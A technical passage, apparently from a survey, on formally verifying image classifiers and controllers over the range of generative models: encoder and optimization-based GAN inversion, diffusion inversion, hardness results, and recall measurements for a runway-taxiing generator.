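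Some encoders react strongly to changes that a person would hardly notice. If c = 10 in the two-pixel encoder, the image (0.2, 0) has the code 0.2 and the image (0.2, 0.02) has the code 0.4. Changing one pixel by 0.02 therefore moves the code out of the certified region [−0.3, 0.3], although the score f only falls from 1.1 to 1.02. Someone who wants to mislead the check could search for such changes. A Lipschitz bound, which is an upper limit on the ratio ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, restricts how far a given pixel change can move the code. For this encoder the ratio reaches about 10.

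### Low distortion against well-behaved codes

"Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation", which introduced the e4e encoder, describes a trade-off that affects any encoder for a GAN that has already been trained. StyleGAN was trained to generate faces with the same style vector in every layer. At its largest output size it has 18 such layers, so an encoder that can choose a different vector for each has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers to adjust instead of 512. It can then reproduce a photograph much more closely, but often by using combinations of vectors that did not occur in training. Although the reconstruction looks right, moving the code in the direction that normally adds age or turns the head produces a distorted face. An encoder that stays close to the combinations used in training allows clean edits but reproduces the photograph less closely.

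A certified region around a code covers a whole set of edits at once, so a certificate needs both accurate reconstruction and editability. If the reconstruction is poor, the region surrounds a different person's face. If the code lies in a part of the latent space that the generator did not learn to use, the region contains distorted images. The verifier may then find a counterexample that is only a generator artifact, or prove a property of images that no camera will record. The code's extra dimensions also enlarge the verifier's input if the region varies all of them.

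A latent code can be likely under the prior and still decode badly. Buzhinsky and colleagues moved the codes of portraits slightly towards zero, where the normal distribution gives them a higher likelihood, and then searched for small changes that altered the classifier's prediction. About half of the resulting portraits had visible artefacts, although their codes were more likely under the prior than those of the unaltered portraits. Moving the codes further towards zero before the search improved the pictures.

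People can also judge how far a region may extend. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* reports a test in which online workers saw a real and a generated chest X-ray and chose the more realistic one. For latent changes of up to 1.0, they did little better than guessing. At 4.0 and above, they chose correctly more than 70% of the time, and the researchers advise against listing verified results for that range. The workers were not radiologists, so the test could miss medically important errors that look natural to a layperson.

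### When an attribute disappears

Hanspal and Lomuscio describe false invariance caused by a lost attribute as a general risk but do not measure it. To illustrate it with the two-pixel example, suppose the second pixel shows whether a person wears glasses, so that (0.2, 0) is a bare face and (0.2, 0.3) is the same face with glasses. The network's scores on the two photographs are 1.1 and −0.1, so glasses change its decision.

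An engineer who wants to certify robustness to glasses encodes both photographs and verifies the segment between the codes. An encoder that returns x1 gives both the code 0.2, so the segment is a single point, and the verifier proves that the score stays at 1.1. The engineer might notice that the segment has no length. The encoder E(x) = x1 + x2 gives the codes 0.2 and 0.5, so the segment has nonzero length and the failure is harder to notice. The decoded images run from (0.2, 0) to (0.5, 0), and their scores rise from 1.1 to 1.25. The verifier correctly proves that all the scores are positive, but none of the images shows glasses. Running the network on the two original photographs would have revealed the problem without any proof.

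The choice of reference answer can hide or expose such a loss. In the head-turning test by Mirman and colleagues, the reference is the detector's answer on the decoded image at one end of the segment. If the decoder has removed a person's glasses, the reference is "no glasses", and the property holds all along the segment. Their formula for the moustache test instead uses the photograph's own label. With that reference, a portrait with glasses that decodes to a bare face would fail the test, which would prompt someone to look at the pictures.

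An engineer can also check directly whether decoded images show the intended attribute change. Hanspal and Lomuscio trained a detector for changes such as shear and rotation, and measured how often it recognised the intended change in images decoded along the corresponding coordinate. The detector recognised the change less often with longer codes, because training for both good reconstructions and distinct attribute changes became harder. A longer code can therefore lower the average pixel error but make the attribute under test harder to control.

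### AuditAI: verifying what follows the encoder

The auditing paper's framework, AuditAI, first assumes an encoder and a generator that exactly inverts it. Under that assumption, a verifier takes a range of face angles, computes a box in pixel space that contains all the corresponding images, and passes the box through the classifier. It then looks for the largest range over which the classifier is still correct. The paper abandons this plan partly because developers seldom have such a generator. The box is also much larger than the set of images it encloses, so the verifier might certify a rotation of only 1°.

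The relaxed version divides the classifier into the encoder e and a smaller network f_d that works on the codes, so that f(x) = f_d(e(x)). The generative model uses the same encoder. The training loss has three terms, which reward correct answers, answers that a verifier can prove over a range of codes, and a good generative model. The proof then covers only f_d, not the generator. In the experiments, f_d had five fully connected layers, and the encoders came from several of the schemes above. The ImageNet test used BigBiGAN, a large descendant of BiGAN, and the tests on X-rays, faces and towers used encoders trained for GANs that had already been trained.

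Reconstruction error does not enter the proof when the classifier f consists of the encoder e followed by a classifier f_d that takes only the code as input. If the code e(x) of a real photograph lies in the certified set, the certified output of f_d for that code is exactly the output of f on the photograph. The claim of invariance also remains true when the encoder drops an attribute. If a face gets the same code with and without glasses, f gives both images the same answer, because its output depends only on the code. That answer may be wrong for one of them.

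However, the method requires a classifier built around the generative model's encoder, so it does not certify an existing network as it stands. The proved ranges are also modest. For a classifier that detects glasses, 1% of test images had no proof under changes of pose at a latent radius of 0.5, 20% at 1.0 and 48% at 2.0.

The proof also does not cover how the encoder responds to changes in pixels. To test this, the researchers altered the brightness of images directly and checked whether small pixel changes could still defeat the classifier on images that AuditAI had certified. They counted 96 vulnerable images out of 1,000 at a radius of 0.5 and 85 at 1.5, and concluded that the certification is robust. For a safety case, nearly one image in ten is a high rate. The true rate may be lower, because the bounding method they used to identify vulnerable images can prove that no attack exists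 but can also flag images that are not vulnerable.

The researchers also trained a classifier on one hospital dataset of chest X-rays and tested it on 5,000 images from another. Its accuracy for pneumonia was 84%, compared with 80% for a classifier with certified training in pixel space. They suggest this is because more of the new images fell within AuditAI's larger verified ranges. The accuracy figures are consistent with that explanation but don't test it, because they don't show how many of the 5,000 codes lay in a verified range.

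At deployment, a user encodes the new image and checks whether the relevant coordinate lies in an interval printed on a specification sheet. One way the paper computes this interval is from the verified ranges of all training images. The lower end is the mean of their lower ends minus one standard deviation, and the upper end is the mean of their upper ends plus one standard deviation. Suppose two training images have the values 0 and 10 on the pose coordinate, and the verifier proves a radius of 1 around each. The proofs cover [−1, 1] and [9, 11], but the formula gives [−1, 11], so a new image with the value 5 passes the check although no proof covers it. Even an image with the value 0.5 may lie outside every proof, because each proof holds the other coordinates fixed at the values of one training image.

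## Finding the code by optimization

An engineer can search for each image's code separately, by minimizing ‖x − G(z)‖ over the allowed codes z, instead of training an encoder. This requires only the generator's weights, so it also works for a generator that already appears in a finished proof. It is slower, because one image takes hundreds or thousands of passes through G instead of one pass through E, and the search can stop at a wrong code.

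### The search step by step

The basic algorithm is short:

1. Choose a starting code, usually a random draw from the distribution of codes used in training.
2. Generate G(z) and compute the loss L(z) = ‖x − G(z)‖².
3. Compute the gradient ∇L(z), which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and replace z with z − η∇L(z), where η is a small step size. The weights of G stay fixed.
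4. If a coordinate of the new code has left its allowed interval, clip it to the nearest end of the interval.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops falling.
6. Start again from other codes and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Clipping suits a box-shaped domain. When the prior is a normal distribution, developers often add a penalty β‖z‖² to the loss instead, which pulls the code towards likely values. The penalty only discourages codes far from the origin, so the optimized code can still fall outside the domain that a proof assumes.

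The interval in step 4 should be the generator's whole domain if the engineer wants to know where the image's best code lies. Clipping to the certified region Zc would put every image's code inside it, even the code for an image of a lorry. The search would then measure the distance from x to the nearest certified image, which is useful, but the resulting code could not be used to test membership in Zc.

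### Two minima

A small generator shows how the search goes wrong. Let G(z) = (z², 0.4z) for codes between −1.5 and 1.5, and let the image be (1, 0.4), which G produces exactly from z = 1. The loss is

L(z) = (z² − 1)² + 0.16(z − 1)².

The first pixel is the same for z and −z, so a code near −1 gets that pixel almost right and only the second one wrong. This creates a second minimum at about −0.91, where the distance to the image is 0.78. With η = 0.1, a search that starts at 0 moves to 0.032 and eventually reaches 1. A search that starts at −0.5 moves to −0.602 and ends at −0.91. If the certified region is [0.8, 1.2], the engineer concludes from the second search that the image lies outside it, although the generator makes this exact image from a certified code.

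Restarts help here because every start above about −0.09 leads to the right code. Those starts make up 53% of the domain, so five random starts all fail only about 2% of the time. For a real generator, nobody knows what share of starts succeed. It is encouraging when several restarts end at the same code, but this doesn't prove that no better code exists.

### Which distance, and where to start

Wrong minima become a serious problem in large generators when the search compares raw pixels. Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019), in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images*, inverted BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet pictures, at 128 by 128 pixels. With squared pixel error alone, the search frequently got stuck, even on pictures BigGAN itself had generated. When they added a second term to the loss, the distance between the features a trained image classifier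 computes for the target and for the reconstruction, the search recovered 1,000 generated pictures with negligible error.

The same search, run on 1,000 real photographs, returned pictures with related content that differed substantially from the originals. Pividori and colleagues conclude that the latent space cannot represent those photographs. As in Bora and colleagues' experiment, their conclusion assumes that the search works equally well on real images.

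Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, found that minimizing pixel error alone could not produce high-quality matches for StyleGAN, so they combined it with a feature distance. Such distances are called perceptual because they follow human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

Using a perceptual distance is a drawback for a certificate, because the code that minimizes it may not have the smallest pixel distance, and range error, as defined earlier, is a pixel distance. An engineer can let the perceptual term guide the search, but should then report the pixel residual of the code it returns. Creswell and Bharath raise an older objection in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*. Features learned from photographs may be useless for handwritten characters, and adding a second network makes it harder to tell what the generator has learned.

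The starting point also affects the search. Abdal and colleagues compared a random start with a start at StyleGAN's average code. For faces, the average code led to a lower final loss (30,900 against 35,100). For dogs, which the face generator had never seen, the random start gave the lower loss (84,500 against 92,200). *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) found that in large latent generative models, which generate a code first and then decode it into a picture, starting closer to the true code made the search converge faster and to a lower loss.

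An encoder is the obvious way to get a starting point close to the right code. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (Roich, Mokady and colleagues, 2021) describes such a hybrid from earlier work, in which developers first train an encoder and then optimize directly. The encoder does not have to be accurate. In the example above, any guess between −0.09 and 1.5 is good enough. But if the encoder returns −0.5, the search ends at the wrong minimum every time, so careful developers also use some random starts.

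Plain optimization still fails on some generators. *Towards geological inference with process-based and deep generative modeling, part 2* (2025) tried to find codes whose generated river deposits match the rock observed in a few wells. Latent optimization was the only approach tested that systematically missed a 1% error threshold. A two-dimensional slice through the error landscape showed a large, seemingly flat area, where gradients give the search almost no direction. Matching a few wells leaves far more freedom than matching every pixel, so image inversion may be easier.

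### Early experiments on digits and characters

Creswell and Bharath (2016) were among the first to apply the algorithm to already trained GANs. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Omniglot, a dataset of characters from 50 alphabets. The Omniglot generator was trained on 30 alphabets, and the test characters came from the other 20. They drew the starting codes from the prior and minimized a per-pixel cross-entropy instead of the squared distance above. They compared searches with and without clipping for generators with a uniform prior, and with and without a penalty on the mean and spread of the codes for generators with a normal prior. The table gives the mean absolute error per pixel.

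| Images | Prior on the code | No constraint | With clipping or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| MNIST | Normal | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Omniglot | Uniform | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Omniglot | Normal | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The constraints never reduced the error, and on Omniglot, clipping nearly doubled it. The Omniglot result suggests that some of the best matches came from codes outside the interval used in training, and a certificate proved over that interval doesn't cover those codes. Creswell and Bharath considered it good news that the constraints didn't help, since it meant that one procedure would work whatever the prior.

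Batch normalisation, a common layer type, rescales its values by the mean and spread over a whole batch of inputs. A single code can give meaningless statistics, so Creswell and Bharath inverted a mixed batch of images together. The picture made from one code then depends slightly on the other codes in the batch. A verifier needs a fixed function, so the engineer has to freeze the statistics before the proof and use the same frozen generator for the inversion.

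*Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* uses a penalty based on the likelihood of the code and runs the same search on several generators. On 100 celebrity portraits, the mean squared error was 0.118 for a basic GAN, 0.109 for one trained with added noise and 0.042 for a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is easier to train. Since the search was the same each time, most of the difference probably comes from the generators. None of the three could reproduce a face in profile, so a certificate for head rotation built on any of them would not cover the most extreme poses. The penalty did not always make reconstructions more faithful, but it helped keep them looking like images from the dataset.

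### What theory says about the search

There is almost certainly no fast algorithm that finds the best code for every network with ReLU layers. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) shows that deciding whether any code produces a given output exactly is NP-complete for these networks. A fast method that worked on all of them would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

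Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a generator. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three parts, such as "a or b or not c". The network has one input per variable, equal to 1 for true and −1 for false. It also has one neuron per clause, which outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause fail and 0 otherwise. For the clause above, the neuron computes ReLU(−a − b + c − 2), which is 1 only when a = b = −1 and c = 1. A last neuron adds these outputs, so the network outputs 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. Finding a code for the output 0 therefore solves the puzzle. Extra layers that force each input to 1 or −1 extend the proof to real-valued codes.

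*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) shows that, under a standard conjecture about logic puzzles, no algorithm can decide exact inversion for every generator with n latent inputs in substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Under a weaker conjecture, the time needed to decide whether a generator can produce anything within Euclidean distance δ of x also grows exponentially with n. Measuring range error requires answering this second question, so the bound also applies to exact search with a verifier.

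These are worst-case results that rely on generators built to encode logic puzzles, unlike generators trained on photographs. They rule out a fast method guaranteed to work for every generator, but they don't show that any particular generator is hard to invert.

Other theorems identify generators that are easy to invert. Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, studied ReLU networks whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and whose layers each grow by more than a logarithmic factor. If z* is the code that produced the target, then with high probability the loss has a downhill direction everywhere except at zero, which is a local maximum, and in two small neighbourhoods. One is around z* and the other is around a negative multiple of z*, which is the only wrong place where gradient descent can stop.

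Cocola (2022) uses this structure in *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors*, which analyses a version of gradient descent that compares the losses at z and −z before each step and continues from the point with the lower loss. The same comparison would let the search in the example with two minima escape the worse one, since the loss is much lower at 0.91 than at −0.91.

Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis (2020) also weakened the requirement that layers grow. In *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors*, they replaced the logarithmic factor with a constant and proved that a one-layer network needs a factor of 2 for exact recovery. With random weights, a ReLU sets about half of a layer's outputs to zero, and a zero shows only that the value before the ReLU was not positive. A layer with k inputs therefore needs about 2k outputs to leave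 k equations for k unknowns. If every layer is random and at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before, Lei and colleagues can recover the code with high probability by solving linear equations layer by layer, starting from the image. Cocola's theorem allows some layers to be narrower than the ones before, provided that each remains wide enough compared with the code.

A trained generator need not meet any of these conditions. Training adjusts all the weights together, so they are not independent random draws. The 2022 survey *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* lists random normal weights and sufficient growth as the main assumptions, for fully connected networks without bias terms. Image generators usually have convolutions and biases, and many end in a sigmoid. Cocola notes that practical generators often have layers that shrink. *When and How Can Deep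 Generative Models be Inverted?* does not assume random weights, but it still requires each layer to have more non-zero values than the previous layer has values, zero or not.

The guarantees also assume that the target is an output of the generator, perhaps with a little noise, so they don't apply to a photograph with a large range error. Even when the noise is small, Lei and colleagues' bound on the error in the code grows exponentially with the number of layers.

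Their experiments show how much the assumptions matter. On random networks with 250 hidden neurons and 600 outputs, gradient descent always recovered short codes but failed completely once the code had 60 or more numbers. Their layer-by-layer method, which solves a linear program for each layer, always succeeded for codes of up to 109 numbers. On a small GAN trained on MNIST, with 20 latent inputs, one hidden layer of 60 neurons and 784 outputs, gradient descent almost always missed the best code, while the layer-by-layer method usually came close.

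### Better matches outside the proof

A search over z often leaves a visible residual, which developers of image-editing tools have tried to reduce. Their most effective methods adjust something other than z, so a proof about G(z) no longer applies.

The earlier two-pixel example shows this. Its generator G(z) = (z, 0) could be a network that uses the code in two layers and computes (w₁, w₁ − w₂) with w₁ = w₂ = z. A search that can choose w₁ and w₂ separately reproduces the image (0.2, 0.3) exactly, with w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −0.1. The classifier still misclassifies this image, but that does not contradict the certificate, because no single z corresponds to the pair (0.2, −0.1).

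StyleGAN's extended space, W+, works the same way, because it allows a different style vector for each layer. Abdal and colleagues found that searching over a single shared vector did not give reasonable results, whereas searching over W+ reproduced a portrait closely. It also reproduced cats, dogs, paintings and cars, although the generator had learned only human faces. When they blended the codes of two non-face pictures, outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. They conjecture that the early layers draw a face and the later ones paint over it.

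A code optimized in W+ lies outside a region that a verifier certified for a single vector shared across layers, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A small residual also no longer indicates that the image belongs to the generator's subject matter, since a cat generator can now reconstruct a car with a small residual. Verifying over W+ itself would make the certificate cover the code, but the certified region would then include strange images between a car and a cat.

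Pividori and colleagues moved the search to the output of BigGAN's first layer, which has ten to a hundred times as many numbers as the latent code. They first found the best code z, then added a displacement δ to the first layer's output, using a penalty to keep δ sparse. The reconstructions of photographs became nearly as good as those of generated pictures. Without the penalty, the reconstructions degraded as soon as the representation moved in any direction. Almost all the pictures found this way can't be generated from any z, as the paper points out, so the certificate doesn't extend to them.

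Pivotal tuning changes the generator instead. Roich and colleagues first run an ordinary search for a shared style vector, which they call the pivot. They then hold the pivot fixed and adjust the generator's weights until the pivot produces the photograph. The first search matters because random or average pivots did not work. On test portraits, the average squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.080 for a search over shared vectors, 0.043 for a search over W+ and 0.050 for the e4e encoder.

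However, the proof was for the old weights. In the two-pixel example, tuning could turn G into G′(z) = (z, 0.3), which reproduces (0.2, 0.3) exactly at the pivot 0.2. The network's score on G′(z) is 0.5z − 0.2, which is negative for every z below 0.4, so the old certificate is false for the new generator. Roich and colleagues found that tuning lowered the quality of pictures from distant codes, so they added a term that penalises changes to pictures generated from randomly sampled codes near the pivot. This keeps the changes small at the sampled codes but does not bound them in between.

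An engineer could still tune the generator at design time and then rerun the verifier on it. The new proof would start from an almost exact copy of the photograph, and in the two-pixel example it would fail and expose the misclassification. Roich and colleagues also tuned one generator to several portraits together, so one verification run might cover a whole set of reference images. At run time, every frame is a new image, and there is no time to tune the generator or rerun the verifier.

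### Diffusion and flow-matching models

Most recent image generators work differently from GANs and are inverted differently. A diffusion model starts from random noise with as many numbers as its output and removes the noise in steps. In its deterministic form, it follows a differential equation dx/dt = v(x, t) from noise at t = 0 to an image at t = 1, where a trained network computes the velocity v. Flow-matching models learn such a velocity directly. In both cases the starting noise is the latent code, and running the equation backwards from the image gives an estimate of it without a gradient search.

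The errors come from the steps. Suppose the velocity is v(x) = −x. A forward step of size h turns x into x − hx = (1 − h)x. Undoing the step exactly requires the velocity at the old point, which is unknown. DDIM inversion, the usual shortcut, uses the velocity at the new point and returns (1 + h)(1 − h)x = (1 − h²)x, so each step loses a fraction h² of the value. With 10 steps and a starting value of 1, the generated value is 0.349 and the recovered code is 0.904. With 50 steps, the recovered code is 0.980. Text-guided models have larger errors because guidance amplifies part of the network's output, including its error.

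Fixed-point methods, one of several remedies, solve for the old point iteratively. In the example, they start from the new point y, compute y + hy, then y + h(y + hy), and so on, which converges to the exact answer, y/(1 − h). This works when the step is small enough given how quickly the velocity changes. EDICT (2022) keeps two copies of the noisy image and updates them in turn, each with a correction that the network computes from the other. Because one copy stays unchanged during each update, the update can be undone exactly, up to rounding.

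Null-text inversion, from the same year, optimizes a separate embedding of the empty prompt for every sampling step until the model reproduces the photograph. These per-step embeddings are the counterpart of the per-layer codes in W+, and for the same reason, a certificate for the original latent space doesn't cover them.

Flow-matching models such as FLUX generate pictures in few steps, so each step is large and approximating it introduces more error. RF-Solver and FireFlow, two methods from late 2024 presented at conferences in 2025, reduce this error with second-order steps, which also estimate how the velocity changes during the step. FireFlow reuses a velocity from the previous step, so it needs roughly one network evaluation per step. Inversions of this kind are mostly judged by how well an edited picture keeps the rest of the photograph, but a membership check would need a bound on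 the error in the code itself.

Solving the differential equation more accurately doesn't always help a certificate either, because a proof would cover the sampler as it runs, with its fixed number of steps. In the 10-step example, solving the equation perfectly backwards from 0.349 gives about 0.948, but the sampler produced 0.349 from a code of 1. The engineer has to invert the discrete steps, as the fixed-point and two-copy schemes do.

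Exact inversion would remove the search error but leave other problems. A normalizing flow such as Glow, or a diffusion model that works directly on pixels with invertible steps, has a code for practically every image. The residual is then zero for a lorry as well as for a face, and only the position of the code can distinguish them. Models like Stable Diffusion run the diffusion process on an autoencoder's code, so the decoder's reconstruction error remains even after a perfect inversion. For diffusion models, the verifier would also have to handle long codes and analyse one copy of the network for every sampling step.

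## Measuring what the generator cannot reproduce

When a search ends with a large residual, either the generator cannot produce the image or the search missed the code that produces it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, faced this ambiguity with Progressive GAN, a 15-layer generator trained on photographs of churches or bedrooms. Gradient descent on the code failed even on the generator's own outputs. Starting from a code predicted by an encoder gave realistic results, but enough error remained that they could not tell which explanation was right for a given photograph. They therefore searched an easier space that contains the generator's range.

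### Searching from a later layer

Bau and colleagues split the generator into early layers, which turn the code z into an intermediate array r, and later layers G_f, which turn r into the image. They then searched over r instead of z. Every image G(z) is also G_f(r) for some r, so the later layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and usually more. For any code ẑ that some other search has found, this gives

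min over r of ‖x − G_f(r)‖ ≤ range error of x ≤ ‖x − G(ẑ)‖.

If even the later layers cannot draw an object, no code can.

Suppose the later layers compute (ReLU(w₁), ReLU(w₁ − w₂)) and the early layer sets w₁ = w₂ = z, so that G(z) = (ReLU(z), 0). For the image (0.2, −0.3), the closest output of the later layers is (0.2, 0), at a distance of 0.3. The code z = 0.2 produces this output, so the range error is exactly 0.3. For the image (0.2, 0.3), the later layers produce an exact match at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −0.1, so the lower bound is zero, although the range error is again 0.3.

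The lower bound becomes less informative the later the generator is split. Pividori and colleagues point out that each layer removed from the front enlarges the set of possible images, until no layers remain and every image has zero error. Photographs already reconstruct well from the output of BigGAN's first layer, so a lower bound computed from that point would be close to zero and would do little to show which photographs have a code.

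The search over r needs a good starting point. Bau and colleagues trained a small network to invert each layer, joined these networks into one encoder and fine-tuned it, all on generated images. They computed the early layers' outputs from the encoder's code, then optimized small adjustments to those outputs, penalizing larger adjustments. The loss combined pixel differences with a perceptual distance. On 100 generated images, the correlation between recovered and original values was above 99% for both the pixels and the intermediate array. The encoder alone reached 95.5% on the intermediate array.

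They conclude that a large remaining difference on a photograph is unlikely to come from the search. That is a reasonable inference about a missing person or car, but it doesn't prove a lower bound. The 99% figure comes from images inside the generator's range, and a photograph lies outside it. The penalty may also keep r from reaching a closer match. A proof would need the true minimum over r, but this search, like the ones over z, is local.

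### Which objects disappear

The generators mostly left out difficult objects instead of drawing them badly. The reconstruction of a church with a large human figure in front of it showed the church without the person, and the parallel lines of a fence also vanished. The bedroom model omitted or underrepresented classes including people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. When Bau and colleagues gave it a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the reconstruction looked like a bed with a white sheet.

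*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* identifies the object classes a generator underproduces with a test that needs no inversion. A segmentation network labels every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images with one of 336 object classes, and the test compares the area each class covers in the two sets. The Fréchet segmentation distance summarises the differences in the means and covariances of these areas. For bedrooms it was 428.4 for a Wasserstein GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's distance was well above sampling noise. StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

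An engineer could run this comparison before any verification, on a generator of any size. However, it only detects classes that the segmentation network was trained to recognize, which may not include skid marks or cracked lenses.

### Exact search with a verifier

For a small ReLU generator, a verifier can find the generated image closest to a given real image and prove that none is closer. The latent codes divide into regions, and within each region every ReLU neuron stays either on or off. G is then a linear function plus a constant on that region, so finding the closest image is a convex problem, which means any local minimum is the global one for that region. The smallest distance over all regions is the range error. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how to extend verifiers from answering yes-or-no questions to finding an optimum.

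A ReLU network can compute the generator G(z) = (|z|, 0.4z) for codes between −1.5 and 1.5, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Suppose the real image is (1, 0.5). Codes above zero generate images on the line (z, 0.4z), and the closest is at z ≈ 1.03, at a distance of 0.093. Codes below zero generate images on the line (−z, 0.4z), and the closest is at z ≈ −0.69, at a distance of 0.84. Gradient descent from any negative start ends at −0.69 and gives 0.84. The exact method solves both cases and gives 0.093, which is the range error.

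Each neuron can double the number of regions, so listing them soon becomes impractical. Some verifiers instead encode the whole network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable b, equal to 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is on, and the output y must satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ u·b and y ≤ a − l(1 − b). These constraints force y = a when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. The solver minimizes the distance to x under these constraints for all neurons. It discards any group of on-off choices whose smallest possible distance is larger than that of an image it has already found. When no groups are left, the smallest distance found is exact up to numerical tolerance.

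Often the engineer only needs to know whether the range error exceeds some threshold, such as 0.1. The verifier can then check whether any code generates an image in which every pixel is within 0.1 of x. If it proves that none does, the range error exceeds 0.1. Otherwise it returns a code that generates such an image.

The exponential worst-case bound on inversion applies here too, so the method is practical only for small generators with few free inputs. The difficulty also depends on the distance. Duman Keles and Hegde prove different hardness results for odd and even p when using ℓp distances, which add up the p-th powers of the pixel differences.

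### Recall on runway images

The taxiing study by Katz and colleagues meets these limits. All its images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and show the view from an aircraft's wing. Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 positions and headings on a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees from the runway's direction. They cropped each image, converted it to greyscale, reduced it to 8 by 16 pixels and shifted its brightness so that the pixels averaged 0.5. They trained the generator on these 10,000 images.

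The generator's two latents, each between −1 and 1, are meant to capture image variation that the aircraft's state (its sideways position and heading) does not determine, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Most verifiers require fully connected ReLU networks, so Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN and then replaced its generator with a simpler network of four hidden layers with 256 neurons each. They tried training this network adversarially, against the convolutional GAN's discriminator. They also tried supervised training, in which the network learned to copy the convolutional generator's images, with a small additional reward for images that the discriminator scored as realistic.

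To compare the two generators, they measured how well each covered the training images. For each image, they held the state at its recorded value and used a verifier to find the pair of latents whose generated image was closest in Euclidean distance. Recall is the fraction of training images whose distance is at most a chosen value r_max, and varying r_max gives a curve. Because the state is fixed, this distance can be larger than the range error, which is minimized over states as well as latents. The fixed-state distance matters more for a controller, because if an image matched only at a different position, the proof would assume the wrong steering.

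The supervised generator's distances were smaller and more tightly grouped than the adversarially trained generator's. In its worst image, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle, for a state near the boundary of the sampled range. The adversarially trained generator had collapsed and seemed to produce only views between centreline dashes, so for some training images it missed large parts of a dash. A proof built on it would have covered a runway with almost no dashes. Katz and colleagues used the supervised generator.

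For scale, they note that changing a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. An error of about 0.09 in each of the 128 pixels gives the same distance. They found that the error was usually spread over the whole image.

The first verification runs showed that the generator often drew artifacts for latents near the edge of their box. Katz and colleagues therefore restricted both latents to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, and they report that recall did not fall significantly. The restriction removes 36% of the latent square, and the final proof does not cover images generated from the removed region. The recall check matters because the verification results prompted the restriction. Without such a check, an engineer could keep shrinking the box until the property held.

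With the smaller box, Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and proved that, on generated images, an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. From initial heading errors below 10 degrees, the controller brings the aircraft near the centreline within 16 seconds and keeps it there.

### What recall on training images leaves open

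Recall on training images is an optimistic estimate for new ones, because training fitted the generator to those images. A generator that memorised 10,000 pictures could have nearly perfect recall on them and still fail to reproduce one taken a metre further along the runway. Holding back some images would test for this, but they would still come from the same simulator and the same 200 metres of runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work, so the curve doesn't measure how far images of a rainy runway lie from the generator's range, or how much a physical camera would add to that distance.

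The method gives no criterion for deciding what value of r_max is small enough. As with the spectacle frames in a portrait, a small distance can hide an error in the few pixels that matter, which here are those that show the edge line. Katz and colleagues ran the controller's perception network on real simulator images and on generated ones, and its errors were similar on both. Simulated trajectories from nine starting positions were also similar. These checks test the controller more directly than pixel distance does, but they rely on sampling, which the proof was meant to replace.

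Recall also does not fall when a generator produces images outside the real distribution. A generator that produced every possible image would have perfect recall, but almost no controller would pass verification on it.

### Sets of altered images

A second group of measurements concerns changes to a known picture. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, uses a conditional VAE to turn a picture x into a set S(x) of altered versions. For a real altered version x̃, they say that S(x) has the necessary subset property with approximation error at most δ if it contains some image x′ whose distance from x̃ is less than δ. This approximation error is the range error of a generator conditioned on the original picture.

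Their Theorem 1 derives such a bound from the training loss. It assumes that, for the pair in question, training has pushed both parts of the loss below stated thresholds. The squared reconstruction error, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, is at most some number M. The encoder's distribution, which depends on both images, also differs from the prior network's distribution, which depends only on x, by a KL divergence of at most half the sum of numbers Kᵢ, one for each coordinate of the code. Then for any α between 0 and 1, some code within radius

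B·r + √(ΣKᵢ)

gives an image whose squared error is at most M/(1 − α). Here r is the radius of the ball that contains a fraction 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, and B is a constant that depends on the Kᵢ.

The core of the proof is an argument about averages. Suppose M = 1 and α = 0.5, so that half of the encoder's random codes fall within radius r of its mean. If every code in that ball had an error above 2, those codes alone would push the average error above 1, so at least one must have an error of 2 or less. The rest of the proof translates the ball from the encoder's coordinates to the prior's, using B to account for the difference in spread and √(ΣKᵢ) for the difference in centre.

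The theorem applies to pairs that meet its assumptions, and checking whether a new pair does requires measuring its reconstruction error. It therefore guarantees nothing about an untested image. Wong and Kolter also show that the error bound goes to zero as the loss reaches its theoretical limits, but they note that VAEs may be unable to reach them. At those limits, the code would carry no information about x̃ and the reconstruction would still be perfect. This is possible only if the original image completely determines the altered one, leaving no variation to learn.

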